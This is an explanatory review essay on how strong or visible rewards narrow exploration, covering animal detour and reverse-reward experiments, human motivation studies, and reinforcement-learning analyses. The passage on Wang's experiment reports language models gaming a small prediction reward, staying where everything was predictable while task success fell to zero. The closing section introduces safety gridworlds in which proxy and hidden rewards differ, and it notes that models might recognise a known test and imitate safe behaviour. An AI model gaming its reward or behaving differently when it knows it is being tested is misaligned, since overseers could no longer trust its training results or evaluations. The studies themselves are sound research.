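The rhesus macaques' errors fell fairly quickly to about half of the trials, stayed there for 500 trials on average, then fell again. Murray and colleagues tentatively suggest that the monkeys could not work out which amount deserved the credit for a good result. If a monkey reaches for one peanut and receives four, it should value the single peanut more, but it has also just seen and eaten four, so it may value four more too. If it reaches for four and gets one, it may value both less. Either way, the difference between the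 two values hardly changes, and the monkey keeps choosing at random. If choosing four instead brings nothing, only the value of four falls, and the monkey can start to prefer one.

On this account, the original payoff explains part of the failure, because its rewards are confusing and also reward the wrong choice too much. This explains why the macaques got stuck at 50% better than it explains why Boysen's chimpanzees stayed well below 50%, since the chimpanzees' success with numerals suggests that they had already worked out the rule.

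Removing the reward for errors didn't help every species. Cotton-top tamarins kept reaching for the larger amount even when it brought them nothing, and hiding the food in the experimenter's closed hands didn't help either. The tamarins succeeded only when two colours stood for the amounts and errors also went unrewarded. Squirrel monkeys needed a delay after each error as well as the loss of the reward, but they could then do the original task and still chose the smaller amount eight months later.

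Kralik later found another way to help tamarins. Four of them chose between one piece of food and three. They received three pieces if they chose the single piece and nothing if they chose the three, but they kept choosing the three. He then gave them a simpler task in which a tamarin that chose the single piece received that piece. All four learned to choose it and then solved the original task.

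The tamarins could therefore pass up the larger amount, but they seem to have lacked experience of choosing the smaller one. A tamarin that always reaches for three can't discover what reaching for one would bring, much like the agent that never pressed the right lever. Unlike that agent, though, the tamarins got nothing for their favourite choice, and a learner guided only by past rewards would soon have given it up. The pull of the larger amount seems to have kept them from exploring, and so from getting the experience they needed.

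Reaching for less isn't always difficult for chimpanzees either. *Chimpanzees Can Point to Smaller Amounts of Food to Accumulate Larger Amounts* (2016) reports that they can point to the smaller amount when doing so lets them build up a larger total, though they still fail the reverse-reward task.

### Food in the puzzle, hunger and cash

A mechanical puzzle is a better test of whether a reward interferes with finding a new solution than the reverse-reward task, because in that task both options are in front of the animal from the start. In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that four monkeys had learned to open a latch puzzle without any reward. When the experimenters added food, the monkeys did worse on the trials with food and on the next trial too. The monkeys already knew how to open the latches, so the food disrupted a learned skill rather than the search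 for a solution.

Ebel and Call (2018), in *The interplay of prior experience and motivation in great ape problem-solving*, came closer to testing the search itself. They gave 25 apes a clear box with a platform inside and a tube on top. Dropping a stone down the tube collapsed the platform and released any food on it. The box was empty for half the experiment and held food, usually a banana pellet, for the other half. The order varied between apes.

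On the first trial, apes that started with food in the box took longer to collapse the platform than apes that started with an empty box. Ebel and Call think the food distracted the apes from the rest of the apparatus. Apes that started with the empty box were also faster when they later got the box with food, so they had learned something useful while the box was empty.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward can delay the discovery of a solution. The solution was the same in both conditions, and adding food gave the apes more reason to find it. But the food was both visible and desirable, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from perceptual salience and how much from motivational salience. The analysis of speed also left out six apes that never solved the task, so it would miss any cases where food prevented an ape from finding the solution at all.

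Birch (1945) varied how long chimpanzees had gone without food before giving them several kinds of problem. According to Ebel and Call, he found that the chimpanzees did best when moderately hungry. Ebel and Call suggest that an animal with little interest in the food may make only a few attempts, while a very hungry one may concentrate on the food and overlook other parts of the problem. On this view, a stronger reward should help only up to a point.

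In people, the effect of a larger reward seems to depend on whether the obvious response is the right one. Sam Glucksberg (1962) tested this with the candle problem, in which participants must mount a candle on a wall using a few objects, including a small box of tacks. The solution is to attach the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. This is hard to see while the box is full of tacks, because people tend to treat it only as a container, a tendency psychologists call functional fixedness.

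Glucksberg offered some participants money for solving the problem quickly. When the tacks were in the box, the offer made people slower. When the tacks were outside, which made the box easier to see as a possible shelf, solvers averaged 3.67 minutes with the offer and 4.99 minutes without it.

A follow-up experiment (abstract on SciSpace) separately measured how long people took to realise that the candle needed a support and how long they then took to use the fixated object. Stronger motivation had no effect on the first time and lengthened the second only when the correct use of the object had to compete with a strong alternative. The experiment tested Kenneth Spence's drive theory, which holds that higher motivation helps when a person's dominant response is correct and hurts when it is wrong.

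The same theory predicts that, in Boysen's experiment, a hungry chimpanzee should point at the larger of two piles of candy even more often than a well-fed one does. When the choice is between two numerals, the trained chimpanzees already favour the smaller number, so hunger should not worsen their choices and might even improve them.

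## The view that detour failures show inexperience or habit

Few animals encounter glass in the wild, so Kabadayi and colleagues advise giving animals plenty of experience with transparent objects before testing their inhibitory control. An animal without this experience may reach straight for the food because that looks like the shortest route. The reach would then be a sensible choice based on a false belief, and weak evidence of how tempting the food was.

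If detour failures show inexperience or habit, practice should help, and it usually does. Song sparrows and parrots, for example, reached perfect scores on detour tasks after repeated trials. By contrast, people improve little or not at all on many laboratory tests of inhibition, such as cancelling a movement they have already started, even though they know the rules. If animals had to resist temptation each time they faced a clear box, they should also keep failing occasionally, even after practice.

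Practice also helps infants. Those whom Diamond tested every two weeks solved the box task about two to four weeks earlier than infants without that practice, which is a small effect for an ability that takes about half a year to develop.

However, improvement doesn't show what the animal has learned. Clark Hull proposed in 1938 that each failed attempt weakens the tendency to go straight ahead, until the tendency to go round is stronger. This could describe an animal learning about glass or one gradually overcoming a strong urge. Some animals may also improve because they become calmer. In the 2018 pheasant experiment by van Horik and colleagues, birds that had practised on one clear obstacle were also quicker to take a mealworm lying in the open beside the next one, so they were probably more at ease with being tested.

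### Thirty pecks at a solid wall

A later experiment by Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, helps show how much inexperience with transparent barriers matters. It tested 62 pheasant chicks that had never encountered one. The chicks first learned to take a mealworm from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and by their fifth trial they pecked the outside an average of 0.6 times. On their first trial with a clear cylinder, they pecked it 31 times. They made about 26% fewer pecks on the second trial, but every bird still pecked at least once.

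A bird can feel the barrier with its first peck, so ignorance of the barrier doesn't easily explain the other thirty. Van Horik and colleagues accept that the birds may have kept pecking to explore the barrier's properties. A chick that pecks repeatedly to see if the barrier will give way is gathering information, even though it is trying only one action.

The chicks then had ten trials with a flat, clear barrier in front of mealworms. For 37 birds the barrier stayed in the same place, so the same route always worked. For the other 25 it alternated between the left and right of the chamber. When the researchers brought back the clear cylinder, the birds trained with the fixed barrier made about 58% fewer pecks than before, while those trained with the moving barrier made about 4% more.

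Both groups of chicks had spent ten trials with clear plastic, so both should have improved if they had lacked only the knowledge that it was solid. The fixed barrier seems to have helped because the chicks learned a routine for getting round it, which van Horik and colleagues call response learning. But the birds with the moving barrier already pecked more than the others on the first barrier trial, before the training could have made a difference, and no comparison group went without barrier training.

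### Old routes and new shortcuts

Habit can also keep an animal from taking a better route. Over a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had taken a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut he later provided. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, dogs also keep to a familiar detour, especially if they learned it by watching a person.

These tests separate habit from capture better than an ordinary detour task does. Once the barrier has a gap, the direct path to the visible goal is also the best one. An animal that can't resist the sight of the goal should take the shortcut at once, but Thorndike's chickens tended not to. Their old route still got them to the goal every time, so, like the agent that never pressed the right lever, they had no bad result to make them look for a better option. The sight of the reward can't have caused this lock-in.

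Shorter training produces a weaker habit, if any. After the ten barrier trials, van Horik and colleagues removed the clear barrier but left its frame standing. Most birds walked straight through (26 of the 37 trained with a fixed barrier and 23 of the 25 trained with a moving one). These birds had practised going round far less than Thorndike's chickens, and had already walked through the empty frame four times before the training. Those that took the shortcut also improved on the cylinder about as much as those that didn't, which counts slightly against the idea that a fixed routine produced the improvement.

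Experimenters have also let animals use a gap in the barrier several times and then closed it. Dogs become worse at the detour after using the gap, and squirrel monkeys also have trouble once it is blocked, whereas dingoes go round as efficiently as before. The dogs' failure is harder to interpret than the chickens', because the old route and the visible reward both draw the dogs towards the barrier. But the reward was equally visible before the dogs used the gap, so that experience must account for at least some of the decline.

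*The Role of the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Medial Striatum* (2009) describes a clearer case in marmosets, small South American monkeys. The marmosets had learned to choose a box containing a less attractive food to get a reward, and the experimenters then reversed the rule. Marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, kept choosing the less attractive option that used to be rewarded. So did marmosets with damage to the medial striatum, a deeper region. If the attractive food had controlled their choices, the reversal should have made the task easier, because choosing that food was now correct.

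### Two kinds of brain damage in marmosets

Wallis and colleagues (2001), in *Dissociable contributions of the orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortex of the marmoset*, tested whether holding back a direct reach and applying a learned detour to a new box depend on different brain areas. Some marmosets had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and others to the lateral prefrontal cortex. To get food from a clear box, they had to reach around to its side. In one experiment the monkeys had never done the task before, and in the other they had already learned to reach around an opaque box.

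| Damaged area | Clear box with no earlier practice | Clear box after practice with an opaque one |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Had difficulty holding back the direct reach | Could hold it back |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Could hold it back and learn the detour | Had difficulty using the detour they had learned |

The orbitofrontal result in the first experiment supports the capture view. None of the monkeys had practised the task, so a difference in practice can't explain why those with orbitofrontal damage did worse. They may have been less able to resist the food. But they may also have been slow to learn from failed reaches, which would fit the 2009 finding that marmosets with similar damage kept making a choice that was no longer rewarded.

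Extensive practice with the opaque box overcame the problem. This only partly supports the inexperience view, because an opaque box can teach a monkey to reach around the side but not that clear walls are solid. As with the pheasants, practising the detour seems to have mattered more than knowing about transparent materials.

After training, the monkeys with lateral damage could get food from the opaque box but had trouble with the clear one. Monkeys with the same kind of damage that started with the clear box had no difficulty resisting the visible food. Wallis and colleagues concluded that the trained monkeys had trouble transferring what they had learned to the new situation. Success with an opaque box followed by failure with a clear one is therefore not enough to show capture, although researchers often take this pattern to mean that an animal knows what to do but can't resist the visible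 food.

This is hard to reconcile with Diamond and Goldman-Rakic's finding that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex disrupts object retrieval in a task that also used a clear box. The experiments used different species and procedures, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Doubts about the tests

If detour tasks measured a general ability to resist temptation, an animal that did badly on one test of it should tend to do badly on others. Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017), in *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, checked this with 67 dogs and five tests. One test used a clear box with a single open side. In another, the dog had to turn away from food in a clear box and press a buzzer behind it. The other three required the dog to avoid an empty cup between two baited ones, wait for better food, and switch to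 an object that had previously gone unrewarded.

The dogs' scores did not correlate across the tests. A further analysis grouped their behaviour into three components, which Brucks and colleagues called persistency, compulsivity and decision speed. Only 35 dogs completed all five tests, so weak correlations would have been easy to miss, but a strong common ability should have produced correlations large enough to detect.

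Results were similar for the 81 pheasants in the 2018 experiment. How many times a bird pecked at a clear cylinder was almost unrelated to how many times it pecked at a clear barrier (a correlation of 0.12). The time it took to get the worm was somewhat more consistent between the two tasks.

Recent experience can change a pheasant's score even when the food and the apparatus stay the same. In *The inhibitory control of pheasants (Phasianus colchicus) weakens*, Griffin, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019) gave chicks 80 choices between a well with a blue ring, which held a mealworm, and one with a green ring, which was blocked. For the next ten choices, half the birds found both wells blocked. The experimenters gave these birds free mealworms so that they wouldn't get hungrier than the others. Immediately afterwards, all the birds had their first trial with a clear cylinder.

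The birds whose rule had just failed pecked at the cylinder about 30% more. Three days later, after the blue wells had started providing rewards again, the difference was gone. Griffin and colleagues could not tell whether the birds had become less willing to trust what they had learned or were just frustrated. Neither explanation requires the worm in the cylinder to have become more visible or more valuable.

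Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that researchers had seldom checked whether the tests measure inhibitory control. The most common test, the clear cylinder, appeared in almost a third of the papers. Australian magpies that did well on it when young also did well as adults, but the scores of North Island robins were not repeatable over a year. Samples were often small, with a median of 12 animals overall and seven for great apes.

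Evidence that different tests measure the same ability is also mixed. Across 36 species, those with higher average scores on the cylinder task tended to average higher on the A-not-B task, but a later analysis of individual animals from the same project found no correlation between the tests. Unreliable tests can hide a real correlation, so Loyant and colleagues think it may be too early to conclude that inhibitory control is a set of separate abilities.

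A near-perfect score on the cylinder task can mislead, because an ape that no longer reaches for the side of the cylinder may still reach straight for food in other tasks. Great apes average close to 100% on the cylinder but only 24% on the swing-door task, where pushing the door in front of the food knocks the food out of reach.

Loyant and colleagues list motivation among the factors that can distort scores, and expect a hungry animal to find it harder to hold back. The evidence from birds is mixed. North Island robins in poor body condition did worse on a detour task, but body condition made no difference to how much pheasants pecked at clear barriers in 2018 or 2019. Body condition is only a rough guide to hunger, and in 2019 the researchers measured it about three weeks after the last test.

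Troisi, Vernouillet and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals*, suggest treating inhibition as a race between a process that starts an action and one that stops it. Which process wins depends partly on what triggers the stopping process and when. A clear wall is a poor trigger for a bird that has never learned what it is. They therefore raised 120 gull chicks in enclosures with both clear and opaque barriers, so that later tests would depend less on learning about transparency.

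### What ignorance leaves unexplained

An animal trained with an opaque barrier has learned the detour, but it may still not know that a transparent barrier is solid. If it mistakes the clear front for an opening, it has good reason to abandon the longer route. This explanation is less plausible when the animal has touched the wall and keeps trying to go through it, as most of the pheasants did.

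The effect of distance is harder to explain by inexperience. Chickens, toads and Köhler's dog all detour more easily when the goal is farther away, even though moving the food doesn't change the barrier or help the animal learn about it.

Fences avoid the problem of glass, but animals may still differ in how readily they treat a fence as an obstacle. Herring gulls, unlike chickens, do better with vertical bars than with horizontal ones, which is hard to explain by the view of the goal alone. *Do ecological valid stop signals aid detour performance?* compared both kinds of bars in chickens, quails, gulls and canaries to see whether the birds' success depends on detecting the barrier as a signal to stop.

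The animal studies support a modest version of the capture view. A near, visible reward can provoke a direct response even in animals that have just used another way to get it. How long they keep trying the direct response also depends on how well they have practised the alternative, what has worked before and what happened shortly before the test. But most of these experiments recorded touches, errors or time to success, and an animal can score badly on all of these whether it tries one alternative or several. The experiments therefore give much better evidence that rewards can trigger the wrong action than that rewards reduce exploration in general.

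## How a strong reward narrows a learning algorithm's choices

Researchers can calculate how much a reward narrows a simple learning algorithm's search for alternatives, because they wrote the rule that turns rewards into choices. In animal experiments, they have to infer this from touches and delays.

### Multiplying every reward

The two-lever agent in the first section followed a rule called softmax. Under this rule, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is the temperature. If a designer multiplies every reward by c, each Q becomes c times as large once the agent has learned the new rewards. Since cQ/T equals Q/(T/c), the agent then chooses exactly as it would if the rewards had stayed the same and the temperature had fallen to T/c.

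Suppose the familiar action has an estimated value of 1.0, the untried one has 0.2, and T is 0.5. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(0.8/0.5), or about five to one, so the agent chooses the untried action about 17% of the time. If the designer multiplies the rewards by five, the gap grows from 0.8 to 4.0 and the ratio becomes exp(4.0/0.5), or nearly 3,000 to one, so the agent chooses the untried action only about 0.03% of the time.

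Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change which action is best, so here a stronger reward does suppress exploration. The calculation may understate the effect, because the 0.2 is only a guess, and an agent that has never tried the action has no experience that would raise it to 1.0. If the guess stays at 0.2 while the familiar action's value rises to 5.0, the agent picks the untried action about once in 15,000 choices.

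Many algorithms encourage exploration by giving the agent a small bonus for varying its choices. Researchers measure this variety as entropy, which is highest when the agent chooses all actions equally often. The weight on the bonus acts as the temperature, and *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) explains that the ratio of this weight to the size of the rewards determines how much the agent explores.

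In the *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) experiments, reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, and the best value differed between tasks. When rewards were too small, the agent chose almost at random and made little use of what it had found. A larger reward reduces exploration, but an agent needs some narrowing of its choices to perform well.

### Algorithms that cancel the scale

Changing the units of a game's score doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't change how much an agent explores. In the Atari games that *ARROW* (2026) used to train a single agent, reward sizes differed by a factor of a thousand. The agent learned the games with small rewards poorly until the researchers scaled each game's rewards separately.

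Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built DreamerV3, an agent that handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. They wanted it to explore more when rewards are rare, but not to explore less just because a game's rewards are larger numbers. To do this, their algorithm scales the agent's returns, which are its total future rewards with later ones counting for less. It divides them by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles. If every reward is five times as large, this distance is too, so the scaled returns stay the same.

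The algorithm leaves returns unchanged when the distance is below 1. When an agent has found hardly any reward, its returns barely differ, and dividing them by a tiny number would magnify their noise. Reward scale can therefore still have a small effect. In the example above, if the gap between the two actions stands in for the spread of returns, the original gap of 0.8 stays the same and the larger gap of 4.0 shrinks to 1.0. Multiplying the rewards by five would then lower the chance of choosing the untried action from 17% to 12%, instead of to 0.03%.

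Standard GRPO also cancels the scale of the rewards, separately for each group of attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, whether a success is worth 1 point or 5. *ViRA* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the scores unchanged. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its spread, so in the same example a success scores +0.75 if it is worth 1 point and +3.75 if it is worth 5. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtracting the mean doesn't change what these algorithms optimise, but the treatment of the spread does.

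However, an algorithm that ignores the size of rewards can exaggerate a trivial difference between them. In *ViRA*'s example, 12 attempts earn the same reward, except that one has a small extra cost. That attempt scores −3.32 however small the cost is, whereas a wrong answer scores only −1 when half the answers in its group are right.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this can ruin training. Wang trained language models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment, where completing a task earned 10 points. The models could also earn up to 0.1 points per attempt for getting better at predicting what they would see next. In groups where every attempt failed, this small reward was often the main difference between attempts, and dividing by the spread made it count as much as a difference in task reward would. The models learned to stay where everything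 was predictable, so their predictions became perfect while their success rate fell to zero.

Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth made no difference. When Wang kept the reward but stopped dividing by the spread, the model ended with a success rate of 51.6%, against 49.5% for ordinary training without the prediction reward. Most of these conditions had only one training run, so small differences mean little. But outside one artificial environment where the models hardly succeeded anyway, the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that combined a sustained prediction reward with the usual division.

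Learning salience therefore doesn't always depend on a reward's size. In Wang's experiment, a reward worth at most a hundredth of the reward for success came to drive most of the learning. Rescaling prevents a large reward from narrowing an agent's choices through size alone, but they can still narrow for other reasons.

### A pull that failure does not correct

Reward scale can explain why an agent neglects alternatives while its familiar action still earns reward. In a detour task, though, reaching directly for the reward earns nothing, so ordinary learning should soon lower the value of that action.

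A greedy learner always chooses the action with the highest value. Suppose it starts with a value of 1.0 for reaching straight ahead and 0.3 for reaching around, and each failure lowers the value of the direct reach by 30%. After four failures that value is 0.24, so the learner switches. Multiplying both values by five doesn't change when it switches, because after four failures the values are 1.2 and 1.5. If only the value of the direct reach were multiplied by five, the learner would still switch, but after eight failures.

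Now suppose the sight of the food adds a constant 0.4 to the score for the direct reach. Even if the learned value falls to zero, the score will still be 0.4, so the learner never tries the alternative. The third column shows what happens if the sight of the food instead adds 0.4 times the learned value, an amount that shrinks as the value falls. The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any animal.

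| Failed reaches | Learned value alone | With a pull that shrinks | With a constant pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The idea of a separate pull comes from Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*. They distinguish instrumental learning, in which an animal learns which actions bring rewards, from Pavlovian responses, which are triggered by expecting a reward, even when they don't help to get it. In one experiment they discuss, a key lit up before pigeons received food, but a pigeon that pecked the key got no food on that trial. The pigeons kept pecking, though less than they would have without this penalty. In another experiment, closer to a detour task, chicks had to run away from food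 to reach it, and they couldn't learn to.

To model the pigeons, Dayan and colleagues give each action a score:

- Withholding the peck: (1 − ω) × (value of withholding − average reward)
- Pecking: (1 − ω) × (value of pecking − average reward) + ω × average reward

The last term is the pull, weighted by ω, a number between 0 and 1. The model chooses by softmax, here with a temperature of 0.2. The simulated pigeon ends up withholding its peck on about 95% of trials when ω is 0.2, but on just under 40% when ω is 0.8, which loses it most of the food it could have had.

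The effect of larger rewards on this pigeon depends on ω. Multiplying the rewards lowers its success rate towards 25% when ω is 0.8, but raises it towards 100% when ω is 0.2. A larger reward strengthens whichever tendency is already dominant, much as Spence's drive theory predicted for people working on the candle problem.

However, the pull in this formula varies with the average reward, which falls every time the pigeons peck and get nothing. They still get food whenever they hold back, which keeps the average, and therefore the pull, above zero. An animal that only reaches for a clear wall gets no food, so under this formula its pull should fade to zero.

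In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) found a similar pull in people. On each trial, their 47 participants saw one of four abstract images and had to learn by trial and error whether to press a button or do nothing. The right choice usually won £1 for two of the images and usually avoided a £1 loss for the other two. People found it easier to learn to press when they could win money, and easier to learn to do nothing when they could lose it. The image had disappeared before they responded, so this pull came from an expected reward and not a visible one.

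Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models, and the best one scored pressing as Q + b + πV. Q is the learned value of pressing, b is a fixed bias towards pressing, V is the average outcome after that image, and π sets how strongly V affects the score. The bias b is the same whether an image signals money or losses, while the πV term depends on reward and falls when rewards stop. The third column of the table uses the πV term with π set to 0.4, and the learner switches after five failures instead of four.

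A constant pull from the sight of food is therefore an assumption that neither model makes, though it could still be right. Dayan and colleagues mention a debate over whether Pavlovian values can change directly with an animal's hunger, without any learning. If they can, food behind a wall might attract a hungry animal just as strongly after its tenth failure as after its first. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, by contrast, adapts the model to count a missed reward as a punishment, so repeated failures would eventually turn the pull into reluctance.

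The pheasants described earlier seem to fall between these possibilities. On their first trial, they pecked the clear cylinder more often than they would have if the reward's pull faded quickly. But they pecked less on the second, which wouldn't have happened if the pull were overwhelming and unchanging.

The constant-pull model also fits the finding that practice helps. If practice raises the value of reaching around to 1.0, the learner in the last column hits the wall twice and then goes around it, even though the pull is unchanged. Covering the food would also help, because it removes the pull. So if practice cures the error, a pull may still have contributed to it, and inexperience may have contributed even if covering the food cures it.

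A constant pull doesn't guarantee that a learner will stay at the wall forever either. After four failures, a softmax learner with a temperature of 0.5 would try the alternative on about a third of its choices. To stay at the wall indefinitely, it would need both a pull and either a low temperature or rewards large enough to have the same effect as one.

Dayan and colleagues also simulated an agent walking to food inside a three-sided fence while a light that it associated with food drew it elsewhere. When the pull was of intermediate strength, the light diverted the agent from some starting points but not others. They compare this kind of competition to how Köhler's dogs behaved at a fence. But the simulation doesn't reproduce a dog pressed against the wire, because the pull towards the light followed the best route around the fence. A pull straight towards the goal would be unaffected by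 the fence, and they say this needs further experiments.

### Rewards that lead away from the goal

Even an agent with no Pavlovian pull can get stuck at a fence if its reward is deceptive, meaning that actions that raise the reward in the short run lead away from the best solution. Suppose a designer scores a robot by how close it is to a goal behind a fence. The robot scores well at the fence, and every route around the fence lowers its score at first by taking it farther from the goal. The robot therefore learns to press against the fence, however small the reward is.

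In the late 2000s, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a simulated robot for ending up somewhere that earlier attempts hadn't reached. In mazes with dead ends near the goal, novelty search reached the goal far more reliably than a search that rewarded being close to it. Its weakness is that a large environment offers endless ways to be different, and most of them are useless.

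About a decade later, Lehman, Stanley and others developed Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the places it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. An agent that explores at random from the start each time may find a promising place once and never get back to it. Go-Explore made large gains on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long stretches between rewards, where many earlier algorithms had scored nothing.

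### When an exploration bonus helps

Many later algorithms keep the task's own reward and add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The task's reward is called dense when it is given at many steps and not only at the end. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found that whether the bonus matters less under a dense reward depends on what that reward is given for.

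In their main task, an agent has 128 steps to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. They trained five kinds of neural network with memory and one without, ten times in each condition. They also tried two exploration bonuses. E3B rewards every step, and gives more for observations unlike those earlier in the attempt. NovelD rewards a step only if it reaches a place for the first time and that place is less familiar than the one before.

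The table gives success rates for the two networks that gained most from the bonuses, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, in that order.

| What the task rewards | No bonus | With E3B | With NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal only | 16%, 17% | 56%, 63% | 53%, 59% |
| Goal, with a small penalty for leaving the path | 0%, 0% | 55%, 58% | 57%, 59% |
| Goal, plus progress along the path | 75%, 67% | 61%, 65% | 78%, 82% |
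| Goal, plus returning to known squares | 7%, 2% | 55%, 62% | 53%, 57% |

When agents were rewarded for progress along the path, they no longer needed E3B, and four of the five networks with memory did worse with it. NovelD interfered less and still helped GatedDeltaNet. So a dense reward like this can replace an exploration bonus, though some bonuses can still help.

The reward for returning to known squares was also dense, but it had the opposite effect. It was worth at most 0.1 points per attempt, compared with 1 point for the goal, yet without a bonus it cut the success rates of all five networks with memory to between 2% and 7%. These agents collected the small, certain reward and rarely reached the goal. Either bonus returned the two networks in the table to about the success rates they had without this reward.

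This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two rewards differed in size as well as in what they rewarded. Each step of progress earned 0.1 points, while each return to a known square earned less than 0.001. A bonus might outweigh the smaller reward more easily. The results with the penalty make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because NovelD ended the lock-in even though its bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty.

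Malegaonkar and colleagues calculate that the penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path leaves the best strategy unchanged. Without a bonus, however, all six networks stopped succeeding. The agents stayed on squares they had learned were safe until time ran out. They still chose quite randomly among the safe moves, so their policies had high entropy even though they had stopped exploring. Raising the temperature makes an agent's choices more varied but doesn't necessarily take it anywhere new.

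The agents could only get stuck like this because they had somewhere to wait without being penalized. In a second task, where an agent had to find a cue and remember it until reaching a junction, neither the penalty nor the distracting reward caused a similar collapse.

Exploration was also of little use to agents that forgot, between attempts at crossing, where they had found no path. With a reward for the goal only, E3B raised the success rates of two older types of network by just three or four percentage points, and the success rate of the network without memory fell from 6% to zero.

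### What a bonus pays for

An exploration bonus is itself a reward, so an agent can get stuck collecting it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised different bonuses perfectly. (An intrinsic reward is one that pays for the agent's experience itself, as these bonuses do.)

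Their main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting it and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. If the agent plays instead, the display shows random digits and colours when it presses buttons. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so watching it teaches nothing, and it can notice the alarm either way. An agent that inspects can therefore work out everything playing would have taught it, but not the other way round.

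Several popular bonuses nevertheless favour playing. One gives a larger reward for observations the agent has seen less often, and every policy that maximises it over any period of at least 64 steps skips the inspection. A bonus for surprising observations also favours playing, because the random digits on the display stay unpredictable. A bonus for empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe, has the same effect because the buttons change the digits.

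Information gain works better here. It rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about which of several possible worlds it is in, and it favours inspection as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. However, it matters how the reward measures a change in belief. In another example, 16 equally likely worlds differ in four yes-or-no facts. One option reveals all four facts at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain gives the first option 4 and the second 3. A reward that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities gives the first 1.875 and the second 3, so it favours the option that reveals less.

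Viteri and colleagues prove that strictly better exploration always yields more total information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. This can fail with infinitely many worlds. For example, if the alarm could ring after any number of steps, an agent that counts all future rewards equally gets the same total information gain whether it inspects or just waits.

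These results describe what the bonuses reward, but an agent in training may never find the policy that maximises its bonus. The novelty bonuses in Malegaonkar and colleagues' experiment helped, probably because the agent also learned something about the path when it reached an unfamiliar square. A novelty bonus is more likely to fail in an environment with endless variety that carries no information.

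### How often to follow the reward

Designers can also change how often an agent pursues rewards without changing the rewards themselves. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent in a branching maze of 127 locations, one of which held a reward. The agent normally moved wherever it expected to gain the most information. At each exploratory step, it had a fixed chance of switching to reward-seeking. It then headed for the places where it predicted reward until it found the actual reward. After that, it had to explore for at least seven steps.

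Agents that never switched learned the maze best, but they were slow to get to the reward because they had no reason to go back to it. The agents that reached it fastest had about a 2.5% to 5% chance of switching at each exploratory step. Agents with much higher chances did worse even at finding the reward. They followed poor predictions about where it was and saw too little of the maze to correct them, and many never identified the right location.

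This experiment shows that an agent can pursue a reward so persistently that it gets less of it, because the pursuit keeps the agent from getting the experience it needs. It doesn't show that larger rewards narrow exploration, since the reward was the same size throughout.

Shilova and colleagues then trained the same predictive model on the paths of real mice that had gone without water and were exploring a maze of this shape. Paths from mice that explored widely produced internal maps like those of the exploratory agents, while paths from mice that kept to fewer places produced less orderly maps. Because all the mice were thirsty, the comparison doesn't show whether a thirstier mouse would have explored less.

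## The view that reward training locks agents into the first strategy that pays

A simple learning algorithm starts a task with no knowledge of it, but a language model can read a map, guess where the goal is and head for it on its first attempt. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward some of the model's attempts from the start. Çağatan and Zhao attribute lock-in to this head start. Their experiments provide the most direct evidence for this view because they used games small enough to check move by move.

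### Safety tests on a grid

The games come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues. Each game has a reward function (the proxy reward) and a measure of safe performance (the hidden reward). The two differ in five of the nine games.

Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. The Instruct version is an ordinary chat model, and the Thinking version reasons at length before it answers. The models had at most 50 moves per attempt and could see their last four steps.

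The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. It left out the aim of the game and the reward rule, because the researchers didn't want the models to recognise a well-known test and imitate safe behaviour. The record of recent steps listed observations and actions but no scores.

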